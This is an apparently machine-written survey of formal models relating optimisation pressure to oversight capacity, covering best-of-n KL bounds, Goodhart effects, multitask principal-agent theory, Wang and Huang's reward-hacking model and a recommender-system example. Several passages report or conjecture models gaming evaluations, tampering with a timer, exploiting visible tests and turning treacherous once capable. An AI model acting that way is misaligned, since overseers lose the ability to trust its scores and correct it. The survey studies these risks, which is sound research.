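# Formal models of optimisation pressure and oversight capacity

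## The two quantities and how they are measured

Formal models of optimisation pressure and oversight capacity are mathematical descriptions of delegation. They quantify how hard the party doing the work pushes for a good score and how well the party who delegated it can check the result. Economists built early versions to study employment and contracts. AI researchers have since adapted them to AI systems and added tools from statistics, game theory and complexity theory. In some models the outcome gets arbitrarily bad as pressure grows, while in others more pressure keeps helping, though by less than the score suggests.

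The *principal* is the person or organisation that the *agent* works for, and the agent is the system, here usually an AI, that does the work. The *true objective* is what the principal values in an outcome. The *proxy* is the measure that the agent optimises instead, usually because nobody can write the true objective down or measure it easily.

When a company uses software to choose what each visitor to its video site sees next, the company is the principal and the software is the agent. Watch time becomes the proxy because it is easy to log. The company would also like visitors to feel that they spent their time well, and it would rather not spread falsehoods, but server logs record neither. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, argue that this gap between engagement metrics and what people value contributes to clickbait, misinformation and addiction online.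 A little optimisation for watch time probably still does some good, since a video that everyone abandons after ten seconds is usually a poor one. The worry is that a much stronger ranking system will find the videos that people cannot stop watching and later regret.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the optimisation process selects for outcomes with a high proxy score. *Oversight capacity* is how well the principal can tell good outcomes from bad ones and act on the difference. The models describe what happens to the true objective as pressure rises while oversight capacity stays fixed or grows more slowly. *Overoptimisation* means optimising the proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving.

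*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with one another, suggests that oversight may lag because agents can act faster and on a larger scale than their human overseers can follow, and the activity compounds as the number of agents grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on the review of AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, assumes that training, tools and hiring raise review capacity more slowly than AI output can grow. This assumption is most plausible where a human must approve each result. Where AI systems do part of the checking, oversight may improve along with the systems it oversees.

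### Measures of pressure

The simplest measure of optimisation pressure is the number of answers, *n*, in *best-of-n* selection. A language model produces *n* answers to the same request, and the principal keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There is no pressure when *n* = 1, and pressure increases with *n*.

Counting candidates does not work for methods that do not draw them, so researchers often use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far optimisation has moved the distribution of outputs from the original one. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the optimised distribution, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. If optimisation changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. If it discards the worse half of the outputs and keeps the rest in their old proportions, each remaining output becomes twice as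 likely, and the divergence is ln 2, which is about 0.69 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms) or one bit. Keeping only the top one per cent gives ln 100, about 4.6 nats.

For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Each output has a rank *u* between 0 and 1, the share of original outputs that score below it. Before selection, all ranks are equally likely. The best of *n* has rank *u* with density *n·u*^(*n*−1), since the other *n* − 1 candidates must all fall below it. The logarithm of the ratio of the new density to the original is therefore ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*. The average of ln *u* under the new density is −1/*n*, so the average log ratio is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This is 1.40 nats for ten candidates and 5.91 for a thousand, and each further tenfold increase adds a little over two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton,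 2022) went up to 60,000 candidates, which is still only about 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although earlier papers had claimed it was an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Drawing more samples can at most raise the good output's probability from one half to one, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit. At *n* = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91 nats, but the true value is 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when repeated outputs are unlikely, which for a thousand candidates requires each possible output to have a probability much lower than one in a million. This is usually true of long free-text answers but never of yes-or-no answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees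 For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of divergence.

KL divergence, even when calculated correctly, is a poor way to compare different optimisation methods, though it is a fair way to compare two runs of the same method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself over many rounds of scoring, produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. Some changes to a model's outputs add to the divergence but are unrelated to the score, while some small, well-aimed changes add almost nothing to it and alter behaviour a great deal.

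Theorists who want to vary pressure smoothly from none to unlimited often use a concentration parameter. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call it *k*, the agent's optimising power. Their main example, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the original probability of each state of the world by *e* raised to *k* times the state's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With two equally likely states that score 0 and 1, *k* = 1 puts 73 per cent of the probability on the better state and *k* = 10 puts 99.995 per cent there. When a developer trains a model to maximise its score minus a penalty on KL divergence, the ideal solution, which Beirami and colleagues write out, has exactly the Boltzmann form. In that solution *k* equals one divided by the weight of the penalty, so loosening the penalty is equivalent to raising *k*.

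Other models measure pressure in ordinary units:

- Resources. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the agent a finite budget of effort, such as computing time, to divide among different aspects of quality.
- Speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell limit how fast the agent can change the world, because what counts in their model is how far things move before the principal next steps in.
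- Relative skill. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rate an AI system and its overseer on the Elo scale from chess, where only the gap matters: an overseer 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

### Measures of oversight capacity

Measures of oversight capacity vary even more, and the differences matter more, because money spent on one kind of oversight may not improve another.

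Several measures describe how good the check is. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant dimensions of quality that the principal's evaluation measures (*K* out of *N* in Wang and Huang's notation). *Error size* is the variance of the difference between the score and the true quality. Cross and colleagues use a *disagreement rate*, the share of possible states to which the agent and the principal assign different values. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, count *bits of preference information*, defined as the mutual information between the true objective and the proxy. This sets a minimum on the length of any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct that proxy. In experiments, the practical counterpart is the number of labels. Developers train a *reward model*, which scores an AI system's outputs, on human judgements of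 which of two outputs is better. Gao and colleagues varied both the number of these comparisons and the size of the reward model.

A second family of measures describes the overseer. It includes the overseer's Elo rating, the interval between corrections in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and reviewer hours. *Flow-by-Flow* states the constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs that need review, *L* is the time a proper review of one output takes, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Two hundred outputs at six minutes each take twenty hours, so a reviewer with an eight-hour day will have to skim or skip most of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a gradual decline in which a reviewer is fully reliable up to some number of reviews and then gets worse with each further one. Turan assumed the shape of that decline and did not fit it to human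 data.

One can also measure how much human review a system needs to reach a given reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. Systems with similar benchmark scores can therefore need quite different amounts of review, plausibly because the errors of one are easier to flag.

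One of these measures can rise a lot while another stays the same. More labels reduce random error in a reward model, but if no labeller checks whether the code is secure, coverage of security stays at zero however many labels there are. Hiring reviewers adds hours but doesn't make any reviewer better at spotting a subtle flaw. A theorem about one kind of oversight capacity therefore doesn't, on its own, establish anything about the others.

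### A case where more pressure still helps

The simplest model with both quantities uses two normal distributions. The true quality of an output, *X*, is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy score is *X* + *Z*, where *Z* is an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance *v*. The agent produces *n* outputs and the principal keeps the one with the highest score. Optimisation pressure is *n*. Oversight capacity is the accuracy of the score, so a smaller *v* means better oversight.

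Two steps give the result. The score has standard deviation √(1 + *v*), so the best score among *n* candidates is, on average, √(1 + *v*) times the expected largest of *n* standard normal draws. That expected largest value is about 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand; Cook, in a blog post on order statistics, shows how to compute such values by numerical integration. Next comes the share of the winning score that reflects real quality. Gao and colleagues prove that for normal variables it is

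Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)),

which here is 1/(1 + *v*). A high score can come from a good output or from a lucky error. When quality and error have equal variance the two explanations are equally likely to account for any given amount of the score, and so half of it is real.

| Candidates | KL bound (nats) | Expected score, *v* = 1 | True quality, *v* = 1 | Expected score, *v* = 0.25 | True quality, *v* = 0.25 |
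|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.62 | 2.90 |

With *v* = 1, increasing the number of candidates from ten to a thousand more than doubles the gap between the score and true quality, from 1.09 to 2.29. A principal who takes the score at face value therefore overestimates quality by a larger margin. But true quality also more than doubles, so the only reason to stop at ten candidates in this model is the resources needed to produce more.

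Higher scores quickly require many more candidates, because drawing a hundred times as many only about doubles the score. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, use the standard result that the largest of *n* normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*), which increases very slowly with *n*. Improving oversight can take fewer resources than drawing more candidates. Cutting the error variance from 1 to 0.25 raises the true quality of the best of a hundred from 1.77 to 2.24, almost as much as drawing ten times as many candidates with the original error variance.

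So an imperfect proxy under strong selection produces harm only if something else also goes wrong, and the models differ largely in what that is. The error might have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so that the highest scores are nearly all error. It might depend on quality, or grow as selection reaches unfamiliar outputs. Gao and colleagues also inferred from their experiments that some other mechanism had to be at work, because true quality rose and then fell, which independent normal error cannot produce.

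### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The usual name for the whole family of problems is *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart put it more narrowly in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure "for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the broad version into four mechanisms:

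- In a regressional effect, selection for a high proxy score also selects for the error in the score.
- In an extremal effect, selection pushes outcomes into a region where the usual relation between the proxy and the true objective no longer holds.
- In a causal effect, the principal's own intervention breaks the causal link that made the proxy informative.
- In an adversarial effect, an agent with different goals exploits the principal's reliance on the proxy.

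The normal-error example is purely regressional. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the only unavoidable effect, since every inexact measure has it, and with normal errors it is also the mildest. The other three can make further optimisation counterproductive. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an extremal case. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. As a causal example, Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many in one area that they slow the wind.

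In 2022, Gao and colleagues described an adversarial effect, in which a system actively manipulates its proxy. They thought their own models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, has since relayed reports from METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI systems, of models that exploited visible test cases or tampered with the timer that measured their performance. These cases fit Gao and colleagues' description, though they do not establish that the models had lasting goals of their own.

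Several mechanisms can operate at once, so a fall in true quality does not reveal its cause. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling them into a single rate of "reward hacking", the common term for raising a measured score by exploiting gaps in the measure. In one mechanism the survey lists, an agent with limited effort puts less of it into the aspects of quality that nobody measures, which requires neither tampering nor ill intent.

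## Delegating work when some of its quality goes unmeasured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out a standard economic model of how an agent comes to neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. At the time, people were debating whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and thought a fixed salary would do less damage. In the model, the opponents can be right even if the test perfectly measures the skills it covers.

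### Paying for one task out of two

The agent divides effort among several tasks. Effort has a cost to the agent and benefits the principal, who sees only noisy signals of that effort. The principal pays the agent a fixed sum plus a rate *α* for each unit of measured performance. In this model, *α* is the optimisation pressure and the precision of the signals is the oversight capacity. A task that nobody can measure has a signal with infinite variance.

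Suppose there are two tasks and the principal can measure only the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best rate to pay for it is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the agent does more of it, and *C*₁₂ describes how much more tiring each task becomes as the agent works on the other. The agent therefore withdraws *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units of effort from the second task for each extra unit put into the first, so the numerator is the value of the extra work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator adjusts for risk, since an agent who dislikes risk (*r*) wants compensation for pay that depends on a noisy measure (*σ*²).

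When the first task is measured perfectly (*σ*² = 0) and *B*₁, *B*₂, *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ all equal 1, the best rate is 1 if the tasks don't compete (*C*₁₂ = 0), and the agent receives the full value of the extra work. At *C*₁₂ = 0.5, the best rate falls to 0.5. If the unmeasured task is also three times as valuable, the best rate is −0.5, so the principal should penalise measured performance even though it has some value. If the tasks instead make each other easier, with *C*₁₂ = −0.5 and the other values at 1, the best rate rises to 1.5. The gap in measurement therefore matters only to the extent that the two tasks draw on the same effort.

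The most extreme result concerns a builder who renovates someone's home. The homeowner can tell whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care, courtesy or good advice, and the job is worthless without them. The builder is content to work some number of hours, say 40, without a bonus, and can spend each hour on either speed or care. For a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to prefer one split to another and so follows the homeowner's wishes. If the job's value is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each, an even split gives a value of 20. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the builder to spend every hour on speed, which makes the job worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

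That case holds only if hours are perfectly interchangeable and the builder will work unprompted, but the milder version fits some facts about business. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms in which the perceived difficulty of measuring each salesperson's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent representatives. They also note that franchisees at fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentives. They argue that a franchisee will look after the store's long-term value because they own it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might not. This pattern is consistent with the model but does not prove it, since owners and managers differ in other ways.

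In the model, an employer can also avoid the problem in ways that don't require weaker incentives. The employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the first worker don't pull effort away from the unmeasured tasks. Or the employer can forbid competing activities, so that the worker gives up less by putting effort into the main job, even without performance pay for it.

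### The same problem with an AI agent

Wang and Huang apply this model to a developer who trains an AI agent against an evaluation. Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal anticipates the distortion and chooses the pay rate accordingly. Wang and Huang instead take the evaluation as given and ask how the agent will divide its effort. They start from five axioms:

- Quality has *N* dimensions, and *N* is at least two.
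- The evaluation covers only *K* of them, with *K* less than *N*.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a finite budget of effort, *B*, to divide among the dimensions.
- With several tools, the number of dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools. (Only the result about tools needs this axiom.)

Effort on a dimension raises its quality with diminishing returns, and the principal values dimension *i* at a true weight *w*ᵢ. The agent behaves as if it were maximising total quality with different weights:

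- *λr*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ for a measured dimension
- (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ for an unmeasured one

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward that the evaluation attaches to the dimension. The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's own objective, drives the agent's behaviour. At *λ* = 1 the agent works only for the score. Wang and Huang propose to estimate *λ* by comparing what an agent does under evaluation with what it does otherwise. They don't claim that such weights exist inside a real system.

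For example, a coding agent's work should pass its tests, run fast, be secure and be readable. Each dimension has a true weight of 1, and its quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. The developer evaluates only the first two, with a reward of 1 each, and *λ* is 0.5, so the effective weights are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With square-root returns, the agent allocates effort in proportion to the square of the effective weight. Out of a budget of 100, it spends 40 on each measured dimension and 10 on each of the others, while the ideal is 25 on each. Security gets less than half the effort it should, but the total value is 18.97 against an ideal of 20, a loss of about 5 per cent. The loss is small because returns diminish, so the first units of effort on security produce most of its quality. At *λ* = 1, security and readability get no effort, and the loss is 29 per cent.

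Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 is the general version. No unmeasured dimension gets more effort than it ideally should, the allocation differs from the ideal one, and the principal gets less value than the same budget could have produced. This follows from the ratio of each effective weight to the true one, which is 1 − *λ* for every unmeasured dimension and higher for every measured one. If an unmeasured dimension got more than its ideal effort, a further unit there would bring less than in the ideal allocation. The agent would accept that only if it had also pushed every other dimension past its ideal effort, and the total would then exceed the budget.

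Extra optimisation helps the principal if it comes from a larger budget and hurts if it comes from a higher *λ* with the budget fixed. Raising the coding agent's budget from 100 to 400 doubles both the value it delivers, to 37.95 out of a possible 40, and the loss, leaving the principal better off. The damage is limited because effort cannot fall below zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the agent can deplete what is unmeasured to improve what is measured.

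Wang and Huang also claim, in their Corollary 2, that better coverage and better internalisation (a lower *λ*) are complements, each worth more when the developer has more of the other. Their stated condition implies the reverse. An agent with *λ* = 0 already shares the principal's objective, so measuring more of its work gains nothing. In the coding example, moving from two measured dimensions to all four recovers 5 per cent of the ideal value at *λ* = 0.5 and 29 per cent at *λ* = 1. Measurement helps most when the agent cares least about the real goal, so the two improvements are substitutes. Working on both may still be wise, because nobody knows *λ* precisely.

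### Predicting which qualities suffer

The developer of a reward model can often calculate how the reward responds to each kind of effort, whereas an employer usually can't observe this exactly for a performance measure. Wang and Huang use this to define a distortion index, *D*ᵢ, which is the effective weight on a dimension divided by its true weight. The developer would use the reward model's gradients to find how the reward responds to each dimension, ask experts or users for the true weights, and could then rank the dimensions by *D*ᵢ before releasing the agent. The unmeasured dimensions would all rank last, with an index of 1 − *λ*.

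Two familiar faults of language models fit the idea. If raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error, the reward model will give user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the agent will tend to flatter. If scores rise with length and the principal prefers brevity, the agent will ramble. Both explanations cover behaviour that was already known. Wang and Huang ran no experiments and list tests of the index as future work.

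One of their rules for reading the index is wrong. Corollary 1(b) states that when all dimensions have the same production function, a measured dimension with *D* above 1 gets more effort than it should. Go back to the four dimensions of weight 1 with *λ* = 0.5, and let the rewards on the two measured ones be 7 and 1.2:

| Dimension | Reward | *D* | Share of effort | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
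| First, measured | 7 | 4.0 | 90.3% | 25% |
| Second, measured | 1.2 | 1.1 | 6.8% | 25% |
| Third, unmeasured | none | 0.5 | 1.4% | 25% |
| Fourth, unmeasured | none | 0.5 | 1.4% | 25% |

The second dimension has *D* = 1.1, and the agent puts too little effort into it. The proof compares each dimension with its own true weight and ignores the competition for a fixed budget. A dimension gets too much effort only if its index exceeds the value of an extra unit of budget to the agent divided by the value of that unit under the ideal allocation. Here that ratio is about 2.1. For square-root returns and equal true weights, it is the root mean square of all the indices.

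The companion rule, that an index below 1 means too little effort, fails for the same reason. If the developer measures only one of the four dimensions and rewards it at 0.9, that dimension has an index of 0.95 but receives 55 per cent of the effort. A developer who followed the rule would increase the reward for this dimension, even though it already draws effort away from the other three.

The ranking of dimensions by *D* is sounder than the cut-off at 1. It puts dimensions in order of effort when their true weights and production functions are equal. With unequal weights, an important dimension can have a low index and still receive more effort than a trivial one, so the index then ranks dimensions by how far each departs from its own ideal. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, rewarding accuracy will also improve coherence somewhat, and Wang and Huang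 accept that such correlation weakens the distortion.

### More tools and lower coverage

Proposition 2 concerns agents that use tools, such as a web browser, a database or an email account. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, whether the agent uses it properly. Each pair of tools that interact adds at least one more, such as whether the agent passes the right search results into an email. If *T* is the number of tools and a fraction *α* of pairs interact (a different *α* from the pay rate), the number of dimensions is at least

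*N* = *T* + *α*·*T*(*T* − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of *T*. If the money and labour put into evaluation grow more slowly than *T*², the covered share, *K*/*N*, tends to zero.

Suppose a fifth of pairs of tools interact and the evaluators add two checks for every tool. They can check everything up to 11 tools. At 100 tools there are 1,090 dimensions and 200 checks, so coverage is about 18 per cent. At 1,000 tools, with 100,900 dimensions and 2,000 checks, it falls to about 2 per cent. Full coverage at that size would require about 101 checks per tool.

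The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the fraction of tool pairs that interact stays constant as tools are added, which software engineers work hard to prevent. If each tool interacts with ten others regardless of the total, a thousand tools have 5,000 interacting pairs and 6,000 dimensions. Two checks per tool then cover a third of the dimensions, however many tools there are. Wang and Huang justify their axiom by arguing that combining tools would be pointless if none interacted, but that doesn't rule out each tool interacting with only a few others. Counting dimensions also treats them as equally important, whereas evaluators can check the dangerous combinations first.

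In the last part of Proposition 2, Wang and Huang make the stronger claim that distortion itself worsens as coverage falls. They derive this from Proposition 1, which establishes that there is a loss but not that the loss grows, and in their own model it need not grow. The table keeps true weights of 1, square-root returns and *λ* = 0.5, and shows the value the agent achieves as a percentage of the value from an ideal allocation of the same budget.

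| Tools | Coverage | Value if each measured dimension has a reward of 1 | Value if the total reward equals *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% | 96% | 95% |
| 100 | 18% | 95% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99% | 27% |

In the third column, the agent does better at 2 per cent coverage than at 18. When hardly anything is rewarded, little effort is diverted to rewarded work, and the agent acts on whatever it has absorbed of the principal's objective. In the last column, the developer keeps the total reward in proportion to the size of the job but concentrates it on fewer and fewer checks, and the outcome becomes very poor. This is probably closer to the case of a developer who trains hard on whatever tests exist. But the damage in that case comes from strong pressure on a narrow measure, so a developer with poor coverage could limit it by applying less pressure, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer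 does by paying a fixed wage.

Wang and Huang propose a direct test in which experimenters give the same model increasingly large sets of tools and observe how qualities outside the evaluation change. The test would be useful, especially if the experimenters also varied the strength of training.

### Whether one overall score is enough

Wang and Huang reject the idea that a judge could avoid this problem by giving the finished work one overall mark. They argue that a single number has *K* = 1, so it controls one direction in the space of qualities and leaves the rest free.

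A single score is enough to avoid any loss if it equals the principal's true objective, the sum of every quality multiplied by its true weight. The reward and the effective weight on each dimension are then both *w*ᵢ, whatever the value of *λ*, so the agent chooses the ideal allocation. This score satisfies Wang and Huang's second axiom, which requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality does. Proposition 1 therefore fails for it. The proof needs the stronger assumption that the evaluation gives no credit for *N* − *K* of the dimensions.

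Like the overall score, a score that measures only speed has *K* = 1. But at *λ* = 1 the speed score leads the coding agent to put its whole budget of 100 into speed and deliver 10 out of a possible 20, while the overall score loses nothing. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk, not by how many things they measure. With square-root returns, distortion can be represented by the angle between the vector of the agent's weights and the vector of true weights. The agent achieves a share of the ideal value equal to the cosine of that angle. The angle is zero for the overall score and 60 degrees for the speed score.

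This helps a developer less than it might seem to, because an overall mark has the right weights only if the judge notices security flaws and takes off the right number of points for them. Asking for an overall mark doesn't help if judges never look for such flaws. Coverage, meaning what the score responds to, therefore still matters, but it can't be determined from the number of scores an evaluation produces.

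### When the agent works on the evaluation itself

So far we have assumed that the agent does not manipulate the evaluation. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating. They note that an agent may be able to put effort into manipulating the measure, and that the principal should then set incentives to balance this wasted effort against the genuine work. This is another reason for weak incentives, even when the measure has no random error.

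Wang and Huang conjecture that AI agents will begin to behave this way at some level of capability. Below a threshold budget *B*\*, the agent puts all its effort into production. Above it, the agent diverts some effort, *m*, into making its work harder to assess, which reduces effective coverage from *K*₀ to *K*₀ − *h*(*m*), where the function *h* describes how well the diversion works. When the budget is small, effort spent on production has the higher marginal return. That return diminishes as the budget grows, while the payoff from weakening the evaluation, they suppose, keeps growing. The two marginal returns are equal at *B*\*.

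A second conjecture is that, if the crossover is sharp enough, the principal's welfare would rise with capability up to *B*\* and might then fall for a while, so that a better agent would produce worse results until someone improved the evaluation. Wang and Huang relate this to the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. In their version, the agent's objective never changes, and manipulation becomes worthwhile only because the budget is bigger.

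They say they have not proved either conjecture. An argument from two extremes establishes that the returns are equal at some point, but not that this happens only once. A single threshold requires the net benefit of manipulation to keep rising with capability. This depends on the function *h* and the agent's payoff, and they derive neither from the axioms.

In the model as written, the agent also has no motive to reduce coverage, because it would lose the rewards attached to the dimensions that drop out. With its effective weights and a budget of 100, the coding agent's own payoff is 15.8 when the evaluation covers two dimensions and 13.2 when it covers one, so it would be spending effort to make itself worse off. Degrading the evaluation benefits the agent only if a confused evaluator gives credit for quality that isn't there, and a proof would have to assume this. The assumption is plausible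 enough, since people do give good marks to impressive work that they cannot follow.

Real agents have taken an interest in how evaluators score them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, their main motive seemed to be to understand an automated scorer.

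### How much principals usually lose

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who worry about AI tend to exaggerate problems of this kind. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described a future in which powerful optimisation for easily measured goals gradually takes over from human intentions. Corporations would pursue profit by manipulating their customers, and police forces would drive down complaints rather than crime.

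Hanson replies that economists have studied delegation for decades and have found nothing like this. It is natural to expect losses to grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so that a principal who gets twice as much done also loses about twice as much to imperfect agents and still comes out ahead. Wang and Huang's model behaves this way when only the budget changes, as the coding agent with a budget of 400 illustrates. Hanson adds that the literature has not found cleverer agents to be worse, other things being equal. Most of its models assume perfectly rational agents, who are as clever as an agent can be, and the losses are still limited and modest. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers to help run the kingdom, where it is far from obvious that the child should prefer stupid ones. He argues that anyone who thinks AI is radically different must show why.

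Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, consulting several economists, including Hanson. They conclude that the literature is weak evidence in either direction. One reason is that Christiano's scenario doesn't require unusually large losses on each task. An *agency rent* is the extra income an agent can extract because the principal can't see everything it knows and does. Christiano told them that ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively rich and influential. People might be better off in absolute terms and still lose their say over the future, or lose much more if a conflict followed. Models of delegation describe the size of the rents but not what agents later do with them.

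In a second class of scenario, a single very capable system does something terrible that its designers never thought of. The usual models can't represent this because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, gave the example of a principal who rewards an agent for cutting carbon dioxide and expects it to capture carbon. If the agent could also cut carbon dioxide with a chemical reaction that happens to kill everyone, the contract would reward that too. Garrett thought economists might have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so immediate, and he warned against taking this neglect as evidence that the cases can't arise.

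The point about clever agents has a similar weakness. A perfectly rational agent in these models usually faces a perfectly rational principal, who foresees the agent's response and designs the contract around it. The worry about AI is that the agent will be more rational than the principal. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce the contract, but they might not be able to if human institutions can't restrain the system. Carlier and Davidson consider the assumption reasonable while AI systems are about as intelligent as people, and they expect people to stop using systems that they can't hold to an agreement.

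I would not go as far as Hanson, but he has a fair point about the burden of argument.

Employers have always hired people who could do things they had not foreseen, and delegation has mostly still worked. Economists could also write the missing models. Carlier and Davidson are most hopeful about models that estimate rents. Rents should be higher for complex tasks that are hard to monitor and lower where there is more competition, and AI systems are much easier to copy than trained workers.

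Interest in the approach has grown as AI agents have come into use. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the economics of delegation and the common law of agency. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the framework to AI agents that delegate to one another, and argues that economists had already defined several kinds of covert disobedience that AI researchers have recently named. Neither the older models nor these extensions establish how large the losses become when the agent understands the work much better than the principal does. To answer that question, a model has to specify what the principal fails to foresee, and the answer will depend heavily on that assumption.

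## How fast the agent acts and how often the principal can correct it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a principal who gives an agent an objective that omits some of the things the principal values. The agent keeps optimising that objective until somebody stops it, so the result depends on how fast the agent works, how often the principal intervenes and what the principal can see when intervening.

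The state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and the principal's true utility *U* rises with each of them. A resource constraint, written *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, rules out states in which all attributes are high at once. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The principal gives the agent a proxy that depends on only *J* < *L* of the attributes; the others are *unmentioned*. The agent then changes the state gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy approaches the highest value the constraint allows, and the principal knows nothing else about the route.

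### Twelve days of a recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use revenue and engagement quality as the proxy.

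Suppose that no attribute can be negative and that the site starts with a random or chronological feed, with attribute values of 1, 1, 7 and 7 and a utility of 16. The agent then raises each proxy attribute by 0.5 a day and lowers the other two equally. If *x* is the value of each proxy attribute and *y* the value of each unmentioned one, the constraint becomes *x*² + *y*² = 50 and utility is 2*x* + 2*y*.

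| Day | Each proxy attribute | Each unmentioned attribute | Proxy total | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 5.45 | 9 | 19.9 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 12.1 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility peaks on day 8, and the gain is gone by day 12. A little over three hours later, diversity and well-being reach zero, so the agent can take nothing more from them. An agent that works twice as fast reaches the peak on day 4 and erases the gain by day 6.

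The proxy rises throughout, so designers who watch only revenue and engagement get no warning. Most of the loss also comes late, with utility falling by only half a point in the two days after the peak and by three and a half in the next two. The diversity lost for each further unit of revenue rises from one unit on day 8 to seven by day 12.

### When the loss has no limit

Under Theorem 1, if the state converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could reduce it a little more, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and raise its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome may not be bad, and it won't be if the floors are tolerable.

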